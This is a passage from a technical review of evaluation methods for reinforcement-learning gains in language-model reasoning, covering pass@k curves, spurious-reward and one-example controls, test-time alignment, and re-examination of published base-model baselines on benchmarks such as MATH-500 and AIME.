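| 1 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 20.0 |

This looks like the pattern Yue and colleagues found, but the difference at 256 attempts is only three problems. The 95% intervals are 15.8% to 37.2% for the base model and 11.8% to 31.8% for the RL-trained one. The comparison also favours the base model, because its score is the best of several decoding settings, while the RL-trained model used only its default setting.

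Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses per problem from both models under the same settings. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base's scores, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. CodeContests is a set of programming problems, and BoxNet is a planning task.

| Test | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
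| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 51.4 → 67.2 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 33.2 → 51.2 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 42.7 → 46.3 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 17.9 → 28.7 | 34.0 → 51.0 |

With more attempts, the base model overtook the RL-trained one on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but not on the other three tests. On BoxNet, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 6 points to 17. Base models therefore don't always catch up, at least within 1,024 attempts.

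The two AIME results are much weaker evidence than they appear to be as percentages. Each change comes from two problems, and in three of those four cases the model that solved the problem did so in only one to three of 1,024 attempts. If training had no effect on which problems were solvable, two changes would go the same way half the time. A problem with no successes in 1,024 attempts may still have a success rate of up to about 0.29%.

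Some losses after training are too large to be due to chance. After training on both mathematics and code, the model failed all 1,024 attempts at a programming problem that the base model had solved 375 times, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, the base model failed every time and the trained model succeeded 74 times. A benchmark average can hide such changes because gains and losses offset each other, so the number of correct responses for each problem is worth publishing.

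### When many attempts reward guessing

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k most on multiple-choice tests. The next table compares a random guesser's scores on four-option questions with the scores Cheng and colleagues measured on GPQA Diamond.

| Attempts | Random guesser | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| 16 | 99.0 | 91.1 | 84.5 |
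| 64 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 92.4 |

With four attempts, both models barely beat guessing, and with 16 they do much worse than guessing. The base model beats the RL-trained one at 16 attempts, probably because its answer changes more often between attempts. A model that repeats the same wrong option doesn't benefit from extra attempts. The base model's 100% score with 1,024 attempts is almost no evidence that it knows science.

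Guessing is less of a problem on mathematics tests with free-form answers, but it still matters. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, and many of their responses are serious attempts. Still, a single correct answer in 1,024 attempts is poor evidence that a model can solve the problem.

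One way to reduce the effect of lucky guesses is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. According to Tu and colleagues, Wen and colleagues did this with a measure called CoT-pass@k and often found larger gains from reinforcement learning than with answer-only scoring. For programming tasks, thorough hidden tests make lucky successes much less likely.

The number of attempts also affects claims about new solution methods. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to classify the strategies in 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions. They found that 12.7% of the RL-trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. But a strategy that the base model uses in 2% of its responses has a 72% chance of being absent from a sample of 16, so many of these strategies may be rare in the base model rather than new.

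### What to report, and which k to use

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for reporting gains:

- **Matched attempts.** Give both models the same number of attempts and plot accuracy against $k$. Use at least three seeds, and report the spread or a confidence interval.
- **Unanswered questions and confidence.** Report how often each model gives no answer, its accuracy on questions that both answered, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a language model does the marking, test whether rewording its instructions changes the scores.
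- **Contamination.** Screen the test problems and include at least one test with no sign of memorised problems.

Counting unanswered questions can change how we interpret a gain. On a factual test, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while an RL-trained model of the same size left 103. On the questions both models answered, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had an accuracy of 12.5% and the RL-trained model 10.0%. The RL-trained model's extra attempts could raise its total score even though its answers were no more reliable.

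Three seeds are too few for a test such as AIME, where ten is a better minimum. The standard also includes shared decoding settings, which may suit the base model badly. Reporting results under each model's best settings as well as the shared ones would cover both comparisons. The token limit should be generous and the same for both models.

The choice of $k$ depends on the claim. If the claim is that users will get correct answers more reliably, $k=1$ is the right measure, averaged over many responses. If the claim is that the model can now solve problems the base model couldn't, both models need the same larger $k$, and the test should be hard to pass by guessing. Supporting both claims requires the full curve, for example at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts.

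The curve should have confidence intervals that account for variation in both the problems and the responses. A simple method is to resample the test problems with replacement and recalculate the difference between the models at each $k$. Both models' results for a problem should stay together in the resampling, since a hard problem is usually hard for both. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences at each $k$ is the interval for the gain.

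## Giving the base model brief training before the comparison

Even with a good prompt and plenty of attempts, a base model may score badly because it hasn't practised the kind of task in the test. Researchers can check this by giving it a little training before the comparison, ideally training that carries almost no information about the subject. If a model rewarded only for boxing its answers catches up with one trained on thousands of checked answers, most of the difference probably came from familiarity with the task.

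This argument gets weaker as the brief training becomes more informative.

### Rewards for format, wrong answers and nothing at all

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for responses to the same prompt.

- The correct reward paid for right answers.
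- The majority reward paid for the answer that the untrained model had given most often in 64 attempts, whether or not it was right.
- The incorrect reward used only questions where that most common answer was wrong, and paid for the wrong answer.
- The random reward paid for each response with a probability of 50%.
- The format reward paid for any response with something in a box.

The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and 65% of its responses contained Python code. The table gives its gains in percentage points. The gains at 150 steps are calculated from the published accuracies.

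| Reward | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps | Responses with code after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28.8 | 29.1 | 47% |
| Majority | 27.0 | 27.1 | 72% |
| Incorrect | 24.2 | 24.1 | 86% |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 | 82% |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 | 93% |

After 300 steps, the random reward had produced about three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, and the format reward about half. At 150 steps these proportions were roughly reversed, so the result of such a control depends on when training stops.

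The figure for the format reward differs between versions of Shao and colleagues' paper. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who argue that this and several similar papers understate their base models' scores, quote an earlier abstract that gave 16.4 points for format and 28.8 for correct answers. The June 2025 version gives 13.8 and 29.1, and the revised abstract of February 2026 leaves out the format figure.

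The controls did much worse on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. The correct reward had a clear advantage there, while the others changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Contamination may partly explain the larger effects on older tests.

They also did much worse with other model families. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500 and gained 15.5 points with the correct reward, but no more than 0.4 with any other. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained at most about 7 points, and only from informative rewards. These failures make it unlikely that the gains from correct rewards came only from changes in format. The failures don't rule out that the models already had the ability but rarely showed it, because only a reward that depends on the answer can pick out a few correct responses from many wrong ones.

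### What the format reward taught

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in its solutions and then makes up the output, since it has no way to run code. Before training, its responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without code 28.0%. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If both kinds of response had stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have raised the score to about 59%, which accounts for roughly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that training may also have improved other behaviors, for example by reducing repetition.

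The format reward affected more than format. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only in responses without the word "python", the gain disappeared. Rewarding correct answers still improved the model under the same restriction. Without the restriction, it had also made the model use code less and solve more problems in ordinary language. Two training runs can therefore reach similar scores even though the model learned different things in each.

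Some of these gains need no training. Starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python." raised the base model's score by 15.0 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a larger gain, 19.4 points, from a prompt of meaningless placeholder text. That is only two points less than the gain from random rewards.

### How a random reward can change a model

Random rewards push the model in no particular direction on average, since a response is as likely to score above its group's average as below it. GRPO can still change the model systematically because of clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, often 20%.

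Suppose a token has a probability of 90%. A 20% increase would take it to 108%, which is impossible, so only the lower limit, 72%, can apply. Random upward pushes therefore take full effect while some of the downward ones don't, and the token tends to become even more likely. A token at 10% doesn't get this advantage, because its limits are 8% and 12% and both can apply.

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing clipping in three ways. None of those runs reproduced the rise in code use and accuracy over about 650 steps, though runs with other random seeds sometimes improved or got worse by chance.

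Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true direction of improvement more closely. Under PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping, accuracy could rise or fall considerably. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. The researchers also tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two equally good actions, and it favoured whichever had been more likely at the start.

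Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains. They found that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone doesn't improve its score. They propose instead that a more accurate model gains because it produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

The outcome of random-reward training varies with the algorithm and the seed, and for a baseline this matters more than which explanation is right. A random-reward control should therefore use the same algorithm as the run it is meant to check, with results averaged over several seeds.

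### One labelled example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem with its answer. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as after training on 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics tests was 35.7% after training on the single problem and 35.9% after training on the 1,209.

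One of the most effective problems is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already do nearly all of it and struggled only with the final cube root. The recorded answer, 12.8, is slightly off, since the cube root of 2,048 is about 12.7. This problem seems unlikely to teach a model geometry or number theory, yet training on it raised scores across all the subjects in MATH-500.

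The paper attributes much of the improvement from training on some single examples, and a large part of the gain from the full set, to correcting the model's output format. It also reports a gain of 27.4 points from training with no reward for answers, only a term that encourages more varied text. But some problems, including the one about the sail, produced gains that format correction didn't fully explain.

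The phrase "one example" understates the amount of training, because the model sampled 1,024 responses at every step, or about two million over 2,000 steps. It mastered the training problem within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising long afterwards. For one training problem, the six-test average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The model may have learned something general about solving problems from that much practice, even though it received only one answer.

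The researchers also used the answers to all 1,209 problems to rank possible examples. They first trained on the whole set, then ranked the problems by how much accuracy varied on each. The ranking wasn't essential, because almost any problem gave a gain of at least 30 points on MATH-500. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned a reward.

Single-example training may not work as a control for other models. Shao and colleagues found that it often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. In earlier experiments with logic puzzles, it had almost no effect even on Qwen.

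### Training every model on the task first

Much larger amounts of task training help when comparing models with different training histories. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same pretraining compute. By then, developers had begun to include instructions and question-answer data in pretraining.

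The researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task data before testing them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. They trained each model on the data for three passes. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

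On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice layout. The newer models seem to have been better at that kind of question in general, so memorised test questions probably weren't the main cause of their advantage on MMLU.

To validate the method, the researchers took only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data. This created a gap between the copies and the originals much like the one between new and old models. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the gap.

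This experiment shows that the method can remove an advantage that came from task training, but also why it can't establish that nothing was learned. The fine-tuned copies had trained on up to 600,000 solved problems, and some of their advantage may well have come from being better at mathematics. The advantage disappeared because the other models then trained on the same problems.

### Practising on the test questions

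Good training data for this kind of comparison is often hard to find, and the choice of data matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its MATH-500 scores differed by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

Their alternative, test-time RL alignment, needs almost no labelled data. It has two stages, both using GRPO:

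1. The model practises on one question with a known answer. This teaches it what kind of response the task requires.
2. The model practises on the test questions without their answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and a response earns a reward if it agrees with the most common answer.

For MATH-500, the first stage took 100 steps, and the second took 300 steps with four questions per step. Multiplying the settings gives about 41,600 sampled responses. The final score varied by less than one point across three choices of the labelled question.

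The researchers applied this procedure to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that others had trained by reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. In the originally reported results, the trained versions scored an average of 27.07 points higher than the base model. After alignment, this gap almost disappeared, and the base model outscored several of the trained versions. The results were similar for models with 1.5 billion parameters and across four mathematics tests.

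The "before" scores came from other papers with their own prompts and settings, but Wang and Heckel measured all the "after" scores the same way. Some of the 27 points may therefore have come from differences between evaluations. Using the same set-up for every score would have removed those differences without any training.

This problem is easiest to see in a comparison based on Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining. Its MATH-500 scores were as follows:

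| Model | Originally reported | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| RL-trained | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Difference | 49.4 | 5.8 |

The 0.6% figure comes from Liu and colleagues, and an unsuitable template may have lowered it. Wang and Heckel both trained the model and left out the chat template, so we can't tell how much of the 40-point rise came from the training.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent lead after alignment, possibly because the reasoning traces in its training data taught it methods that the base model didn't have. This is important evidence for the procedure because it shows that alignment doesn't simply make all models equal. But alignment could still hide a smaller real improvement.

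Wang and Heckel also checked whether the models were just fitting the test questions. They aligned each model on 250 MATH-500 problems and tested it on the other 250. Scores on the unseen half were only slightly lower than on the half used for alignment. The models had therefore learned something that carried over to new problems, which could have been familiarity with the task, better mathematics or both.

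Each case in one clinical benchmark contains a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports, and the model chooses among four diagnoses. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy rose from 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model that had already been trained to follow instructions, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen3 models reached accuracy comparable to that of human doctors in an earlier study.

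The first stage here used four labelled cases, one for each diagnosis. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed this stage. Without it, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because unanimous answers always earn the reward. A weak model can therefore get worse when trained with majority voting. The researchers also advise against using the method for programming, where correct solutions can look quite different.

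### When the control receives the treatment

The main objection to test-time alignment is that its second stage is itself reinforcement learning on the test questions. If the base model catches up after this training, it may have learned the same things as the model it is compared with.

The effect of any brief training $T$ on the gap can be written as

$$\text{gap after} = \text{gap before} - (\Delta_{\text{base}} - \Delta_{\text{RL}}),$$

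where $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{RL}}$ are the points each model gains from $T$. The gap vanishes if $T$ helps the base model more by exactly the original difference. This is true whether $T$ reveals an old ability or teaches a new one. Someone who has already taken a course gains little from taking it again, but it doesn't follow that the course taught nothing the first time.

Wang and Heckel tested the two stages separately on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Practice on the test questions, the stage that most resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, helped more than the single labelled example did.

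Majority voting limits what the model can learn in the second stage. If the model gives the right answer in 40% of its responses and spreads the rest over many wrong ones, the right answer is rewarded, and training can make the model much more reliable. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, that answer is rewarded instead. Training therefore reinforces answers the model already tends to give, but practice on questions it can answer might still help it with others.

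It would be useful to compare the aligned model's pass@1 with the base model's maj@32, its majority-vote score over 32 samples. If alignment only raises pass@1 to that level, it has probably just made the model more consistent. If the aligned model scores much higher on questions it wasn't trained on, it may have learned something more.

If brief training of the base model closes the gap, the gain can be reached with little data and training. In the MATH-500 experiments, the base model got most of the gain from one labelled answer and a few hundred steps, so a new training method that needs thousands of labels should offer some other benefit. A closed gap doesn't show that the original training taught nothing, or that the base model could have done as well without any change to its weights.

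### Random rewards as a test of the starting checkpoint

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tried to remove one part of this objection by using a reward that can't reveal the right answer. If the reward $R$ is a coin flip that ignores the response, it carries no information about whether the response is correct, $C$, given the question $X$ and the training so far, $H$:

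$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0.$$

A checkpoint's reachability is the best average score it can achieve within a stated training budget and set of rules. Random-reward training gives a lower bound on reachability because it is only one of the methods the rules allow.

They applied 500 steps of reinforcement learning to many checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, with either correct or random rewards. They tested the model on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. The table shows the average gain in points at three checkpoints.

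| Checkpoint | Score before | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens of pretraining | Not listed | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5 | Large | 26.8 |

A checkpoint's score before training was a poor predictor of how high training could raise it. Two checkpoints that scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Early checkpoints didn't respond to correct or random rewards, later ones responded to correct rewards, and only some mid-trained ones responded strongly to random rewards.

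The researchers also trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5 points and the pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6. With another set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9. The number of correct responses that happened to earn a reward was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain the difference.

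Another experiment replaced each question with random tokens. A mid-trained checkpoint still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. A prompt can evidently push a model towards useful behaviour even when it contains no problem.

These results are too unstable for a single random-reward run to serve as a baseline. Four of the eight runs produced most of the 26.8-point average gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from an 11.8-point loss to that 26.8-point gain, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. Choosing the best run would also use the correct answers, since the runs have to be scored to find it, while averaging all the runs doesn't use the answers to select one.

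A model may still learn something from a reward without answers. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it might be combining skills it already had, or just finding a more reliable way to write its responses. They suggest measuring pass@k to distinguish these possibilities.

### When to train the baseline, and what to report

A trained baseline is most useful when the base model often fails to attempt the task, even with good prompts and examples, and someone claims that reinforcement learning added the ability. It is unnecessary when the claim is that a model is more useful as shipped, since users won't train the base model themselves.

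The control that gives the model the least information should come first, and the gain over each control is worth reporting separately. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including random or wrong rewards as diagnostic controls. If only a heavily trained baseline closes the gap with the RL-trained model, the base model may have needed to learn something.

The number of labels is a poor measure of how much training a control received, as three of the examples show.

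| Control | Labelled answers used in training | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|
| One labelled problem | 1 | About 2 million responses over 2,000 steps |
| Test-time alignment on MATH-500 | 1 | About 41,600 responses over 400 steps |
| Fine-tuning for GSM8K | About 600,000 | Three passes through the data |

A report on a trained baseline should give the source and number of questions, the number of labels, the algorithm, and the number of training steps and sampled responses. The label count should include any answers used to choose the training example or the checkpoint. The report should state whether the model was trained on test questions. If it was, the final score should come from a half of the test kept out of training.

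Researchers should give both models the same brief training and report each model's score before and after it, using the same prompt and extractor throughout. Readers can then see whether the gap closed because the base model improved or because the RL-trained model got worse. As in a prompt search, researchers should set the stopping point in advance. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, stopping training on the format reward at 150 steps instead of 300 would have raised the baseline by about 8 points.

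## Checking a published gain

A reader can often find out whether a baseline was weak without running a model, by comparing the base model's score in the paper with its score in other sources. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu did this for seven popular papers in a post called *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They concluded that most of the papers reported far too low a score for the base model. In quite a few cases, the RL-trained model scored lower than its base model had scored elsewhere.

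### Comparing base scores across sources

The comparison scores came from Qwen's official releases, which used worked examples, and from the zero-shot evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Both used simple, standard prompts. Chandak and colleagues admit that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model's zero-shot score with a base model's few-shot score. But they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat worked examples, which require no training.

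The table gives the base models' MATH-500 scores, in per cent, for two of the seven papers. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues on training with one example used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The last two columns come from Liu and colleagues' comparison of prompts and weren't part of the review.

| Paper | Score in the paper | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Qwen-Math template | Bare question |
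|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards* | 49.4 | 64.3 | 50.6 | 69.0 |
| One training example | 36.0 | 51.7 | 33.0 | 61.8 |

Both papers' baselines are about 15 points below the standardised scores and close to what Liu and colleagues measured with the Qwen-Math template. The two papers probably measured their baselines correctly, but with a prompt that suits these models badly.

The one-example paper reported a gain of 37.6 points. If the trained model's score stays the same, the gain is 21.9 points over the standardised baseline and 11.8 points over the base model's score when it is given only the question.

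Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, summarises the review and lists a suspected fault in each of the other five papers:

- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* rewarded the model for being confident. The base model couldn't follow the answer format used for GSM8K, and with boxed answers it beat the trained model.
- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* also used the model's own certainty as the reward. Its baseline was zero-shot, and the trained model didn't beat the official few-shot score.
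- VeriFree, a method that needs no answer checker, used a temperature of 0 for the comparison, although Qwen3's documentation advises against this.
- A paper on minimising entropy, which makes the model's outputs more predictable, used a very low temperature for the baseline.
- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* gave lower base scores than other sources, perhaps because of its temperature or prompt.

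These are leads to check in the original papers, because the summary isn't fully reliable. According to the summary, a 26.5-point gain in *Spurious Rewards* shrinks to about 5 points, but raising the baseline from 49.4% to 64.3% leaves a gain of about 12 points.

### What the comparison left open

In the discussion under the review, a reader found the 49% baseline in *Spurious Rewards* credible because Qwen's own paper gave this model only 55.4% with four worked examples. The reviewers answered that Qwen's figure was for the full MATH test. On MATH-500, Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%, *SimpleRL-Zoo* had reported 63.6%, and *Absolute Zero* had reported 64.8%.

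The difference in test sets probably explains only part of the 9-point gap between 55.4% and 64.3%. If MATH-500 is a random sample of the full test, chance would typically change the score by only about 2 points. Prompts and other settings probably account for much of the rest.

The reader then raised a stronger objection, that a better evaluation set-up might add 15 points to every score, including the trained model's. Both published scores would then be too low, but the gain between them would be right. The review had estimated how much better the base model could do but had not done the same for the trained model.

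The reviewers agreed that someone should ideally run all the models in the same set-up. As far as they knew, however, the trained models weren't public, so outsiders couldn't do this. They accepted the reader's more modest summary that the papers provide too little evidence for confidence in their conclusions. They mainly argued that a higher score after training is weak evidence of better reasoning if different generation settings can also raise accuracy.

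### Recalculating the gains in *Spurious Rewards*

The next table shows the gains after 300 training steps with a baseline of 64.3% instead of 49.4%, on the assumption that the trained models would score the same in the better set-up.

| Reward | Trained model's score | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Incorrect | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
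| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

With the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 74% to 46% of the gain from correct rewards. The abstract's description of the random-reward gain as "nearly matching" the correct-reward gain therefore depends on the low baseline. The two trained models differ by 7.7 points with either baseline.

The model trained on the format reward scores below the better baseline, but this result is fragile. The gain of 16.4 points in an earlier version of the abstract would put the model 1.5 points above that baseline.

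If a trained model would also score higher in the new set-up, the extra points must be added to its figure in the last column. A full 15 points seems unlikely, because it would put the correct-reward model at about 93% and the random-reward model at about 86%, both above the 82.9% that Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored in the evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

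They also tested three other RL-trained models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, or 12 to 15 points above the base model. A gain of about 14 points from correct rewards is therefore plausible. The random-reward gain is less certain, because a few extra points in the trained model's score would change it a lot.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training and concluded that the apparent gains mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the 72.2% they measured without a chat template. Against this baseline, the model in *Spurious Rewards* would gain 6.3 points from training with correct rewards and lose 1.4 with random rewards, though the comparison is rough because token limits and other settings differ. The same training barely improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, as expected if much of the base model's gain came from adapting to the template.

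The Spurious Rewards team reported in a later post that its results held across several prompts, which is some evidence against this explanation. The post also links to trained models, so the test that the reviewers couldn't run may now be possible.

### Prolonged training

Some gains remain large against better baselines. One comes from ProRL, a reinforcement learning method that Liu, Diao and colleagues published in 2025. It trains for much longer than usual, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, and periodically resets that reference. According to Tu and colleagues, the ProRL paper reports that the trained model found solutions that sampling from the starting model couldn't reach, and that the gains were largest where the starting model was weakest.

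The ProRL model started from R1-Distill-1.5B. The table compares the two models' scores, in percent. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting model's scores, and Tu and colleagues measured the ProRL model's.

| Test | Starting model | ProRL, as reported | ProRL, measured again | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.7 | 48.1 | 45.6 | 16.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.3 | 33.3 | 33.9 | 11.6 |
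| AMC 2023 | 71.5 | 79.3 | 85.7 | 14.2 |
| MATH-500 | 84.9 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 7.1 |
| Minerva | 30.5 | 48.0 | 39.3 | 8.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.4 | 60.2 | 64.6 | 12.2 |

The last column combines two separate evaluations, so the gains are approximate. But the AIME 2024 scores of three other models differ by only 1 to 3 points between the two evaluations, so the change of evaluation is unlikely to explain a gain of 17 points.

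These are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether the trained model found solutions that the starting model would never produce. Tu and colleagues contrast ProRL with theoretical work by Wu and others, which suggests that RLVR tends to make more solutions unreachable than it adds. Tu's group thinks both outcomes occur, depending on the starting model's strength, the rewards and the length of training.

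Popular tests have few questions that can show whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems its base model can't. *MATH-Beyond* reports that existing base models solve nearly every question on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with about 1,024 attempts. It introduces a test of problems that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve even with many attempts.

If a test is made up of problems that the base model failed, some of them may be there by bad luck, and the model may solve them when sampled again. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 attempts in a row. Researchers should therefore sample the base model again on the chosen problems instead of assuming that its score is still zero.

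### Successes too rare for the baseline test

Synthetic tasks let researchers control how often a base model succeeds. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In one example, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in some games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. All failures look alike, so the player has to decide when to give up on the key.

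If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this lock has changed after $k$ failures is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}.$$

The probability $\pi$ that the hammer works is 21% after one failed try with the key and 57% after two. On a last attempt, the key works with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds about 44%. The best player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

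The researchers varied how often the training games included this switch, then trained each model with reinforcement learning for 102,400 attempts. When the games included it in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, the model learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. The model did not learn it in any of the 90 runs where the games included it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer. Training made the switch even rarer in those runs, because the key still earned plenty of rewards.

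Those 90 failures came from too little training. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed by counting groups of attempts. If one attempt at problem $i$ switches and wins with probability $q_i$, the expected number of groups with at least one such success is

$$D = \sum_i \left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right],$$

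where $N$ is the number of attempts in a group and the sum covers every group in the run. A run had even odds of learning the switch at about 35 successful groups, one chance in ten at about 10, and nine in ten at about 80.

A second success in the same group adds little, so large groups waste attempts. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Repeating the same problems helped, since each repeat gave the model another chance to succeed.

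With this count, we can estimate how much training it takes to find successes that a baseline test misses. Suppose a base model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. If the evaluator makes 64 attempts at each problem, the model will fail all 64 on about 94% of the problems. But if training uses groups of 16 attempts, only about 2,200 groups are needed to get an average of 35 with at least one success. This may be what happened with Qu's Gemma model, whose only successes before training were on a few training problems.

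What the models learned also carried over to other problems. The researchers tested nine pairs of obstacles and tools, and most runs learned to switch tools on all nine or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to it rose by 93 percentage points. The base model's success rate on that obstacle alone would have been a poor guide to what training could achieve.

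These gains hold when the base model gets a single attempt, but may not hold when it gets many. If the base model switches in 1 of 232 attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts will contain the switch. The experiment therefore shows how training can make a rare behaviour common, but it doesn't show training creating a behaviour that the base model never produces.

The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the figure of 35 groups is specific to this game and training method. A lower learning rate, for example, doubled or tripled the number of groups needed. The researchers also tried Olmo-3-7B, but it couldn't play whole games well enough for reinforcement learning.

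### Following each question through training

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, compared the base and trained models question by question. They call a question realised if the model answers it correctly when run in the default way, and reachable if at least one of $K$ attempts is correct.

The table shows the percentage of questions in each category before and after training. All the questions come from DART-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. The first two rows use 300 questions with 200 attempts each, and the others use 150 questions with 64 attempts each.

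| Starting model and training | Realised | Reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO | 55.0 → 69.7 | 96.0 → 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SimpleRL-Zero | 68.3 → 80.3 | 94.0 → 93.3 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on mathematics | 12.7 → 25.3 | 74.0 → 60.7 |
| OLMo, supervised fine-tuning for reasoning | 12.7 → 62.0 | 74.0 → 82.0 |

Reinforcement learning increased all three models' default accuracy, but not the number of questions they could solve. Supervised fine-tuning increased both. This fits the lasting lead of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which also learned from written solutions.

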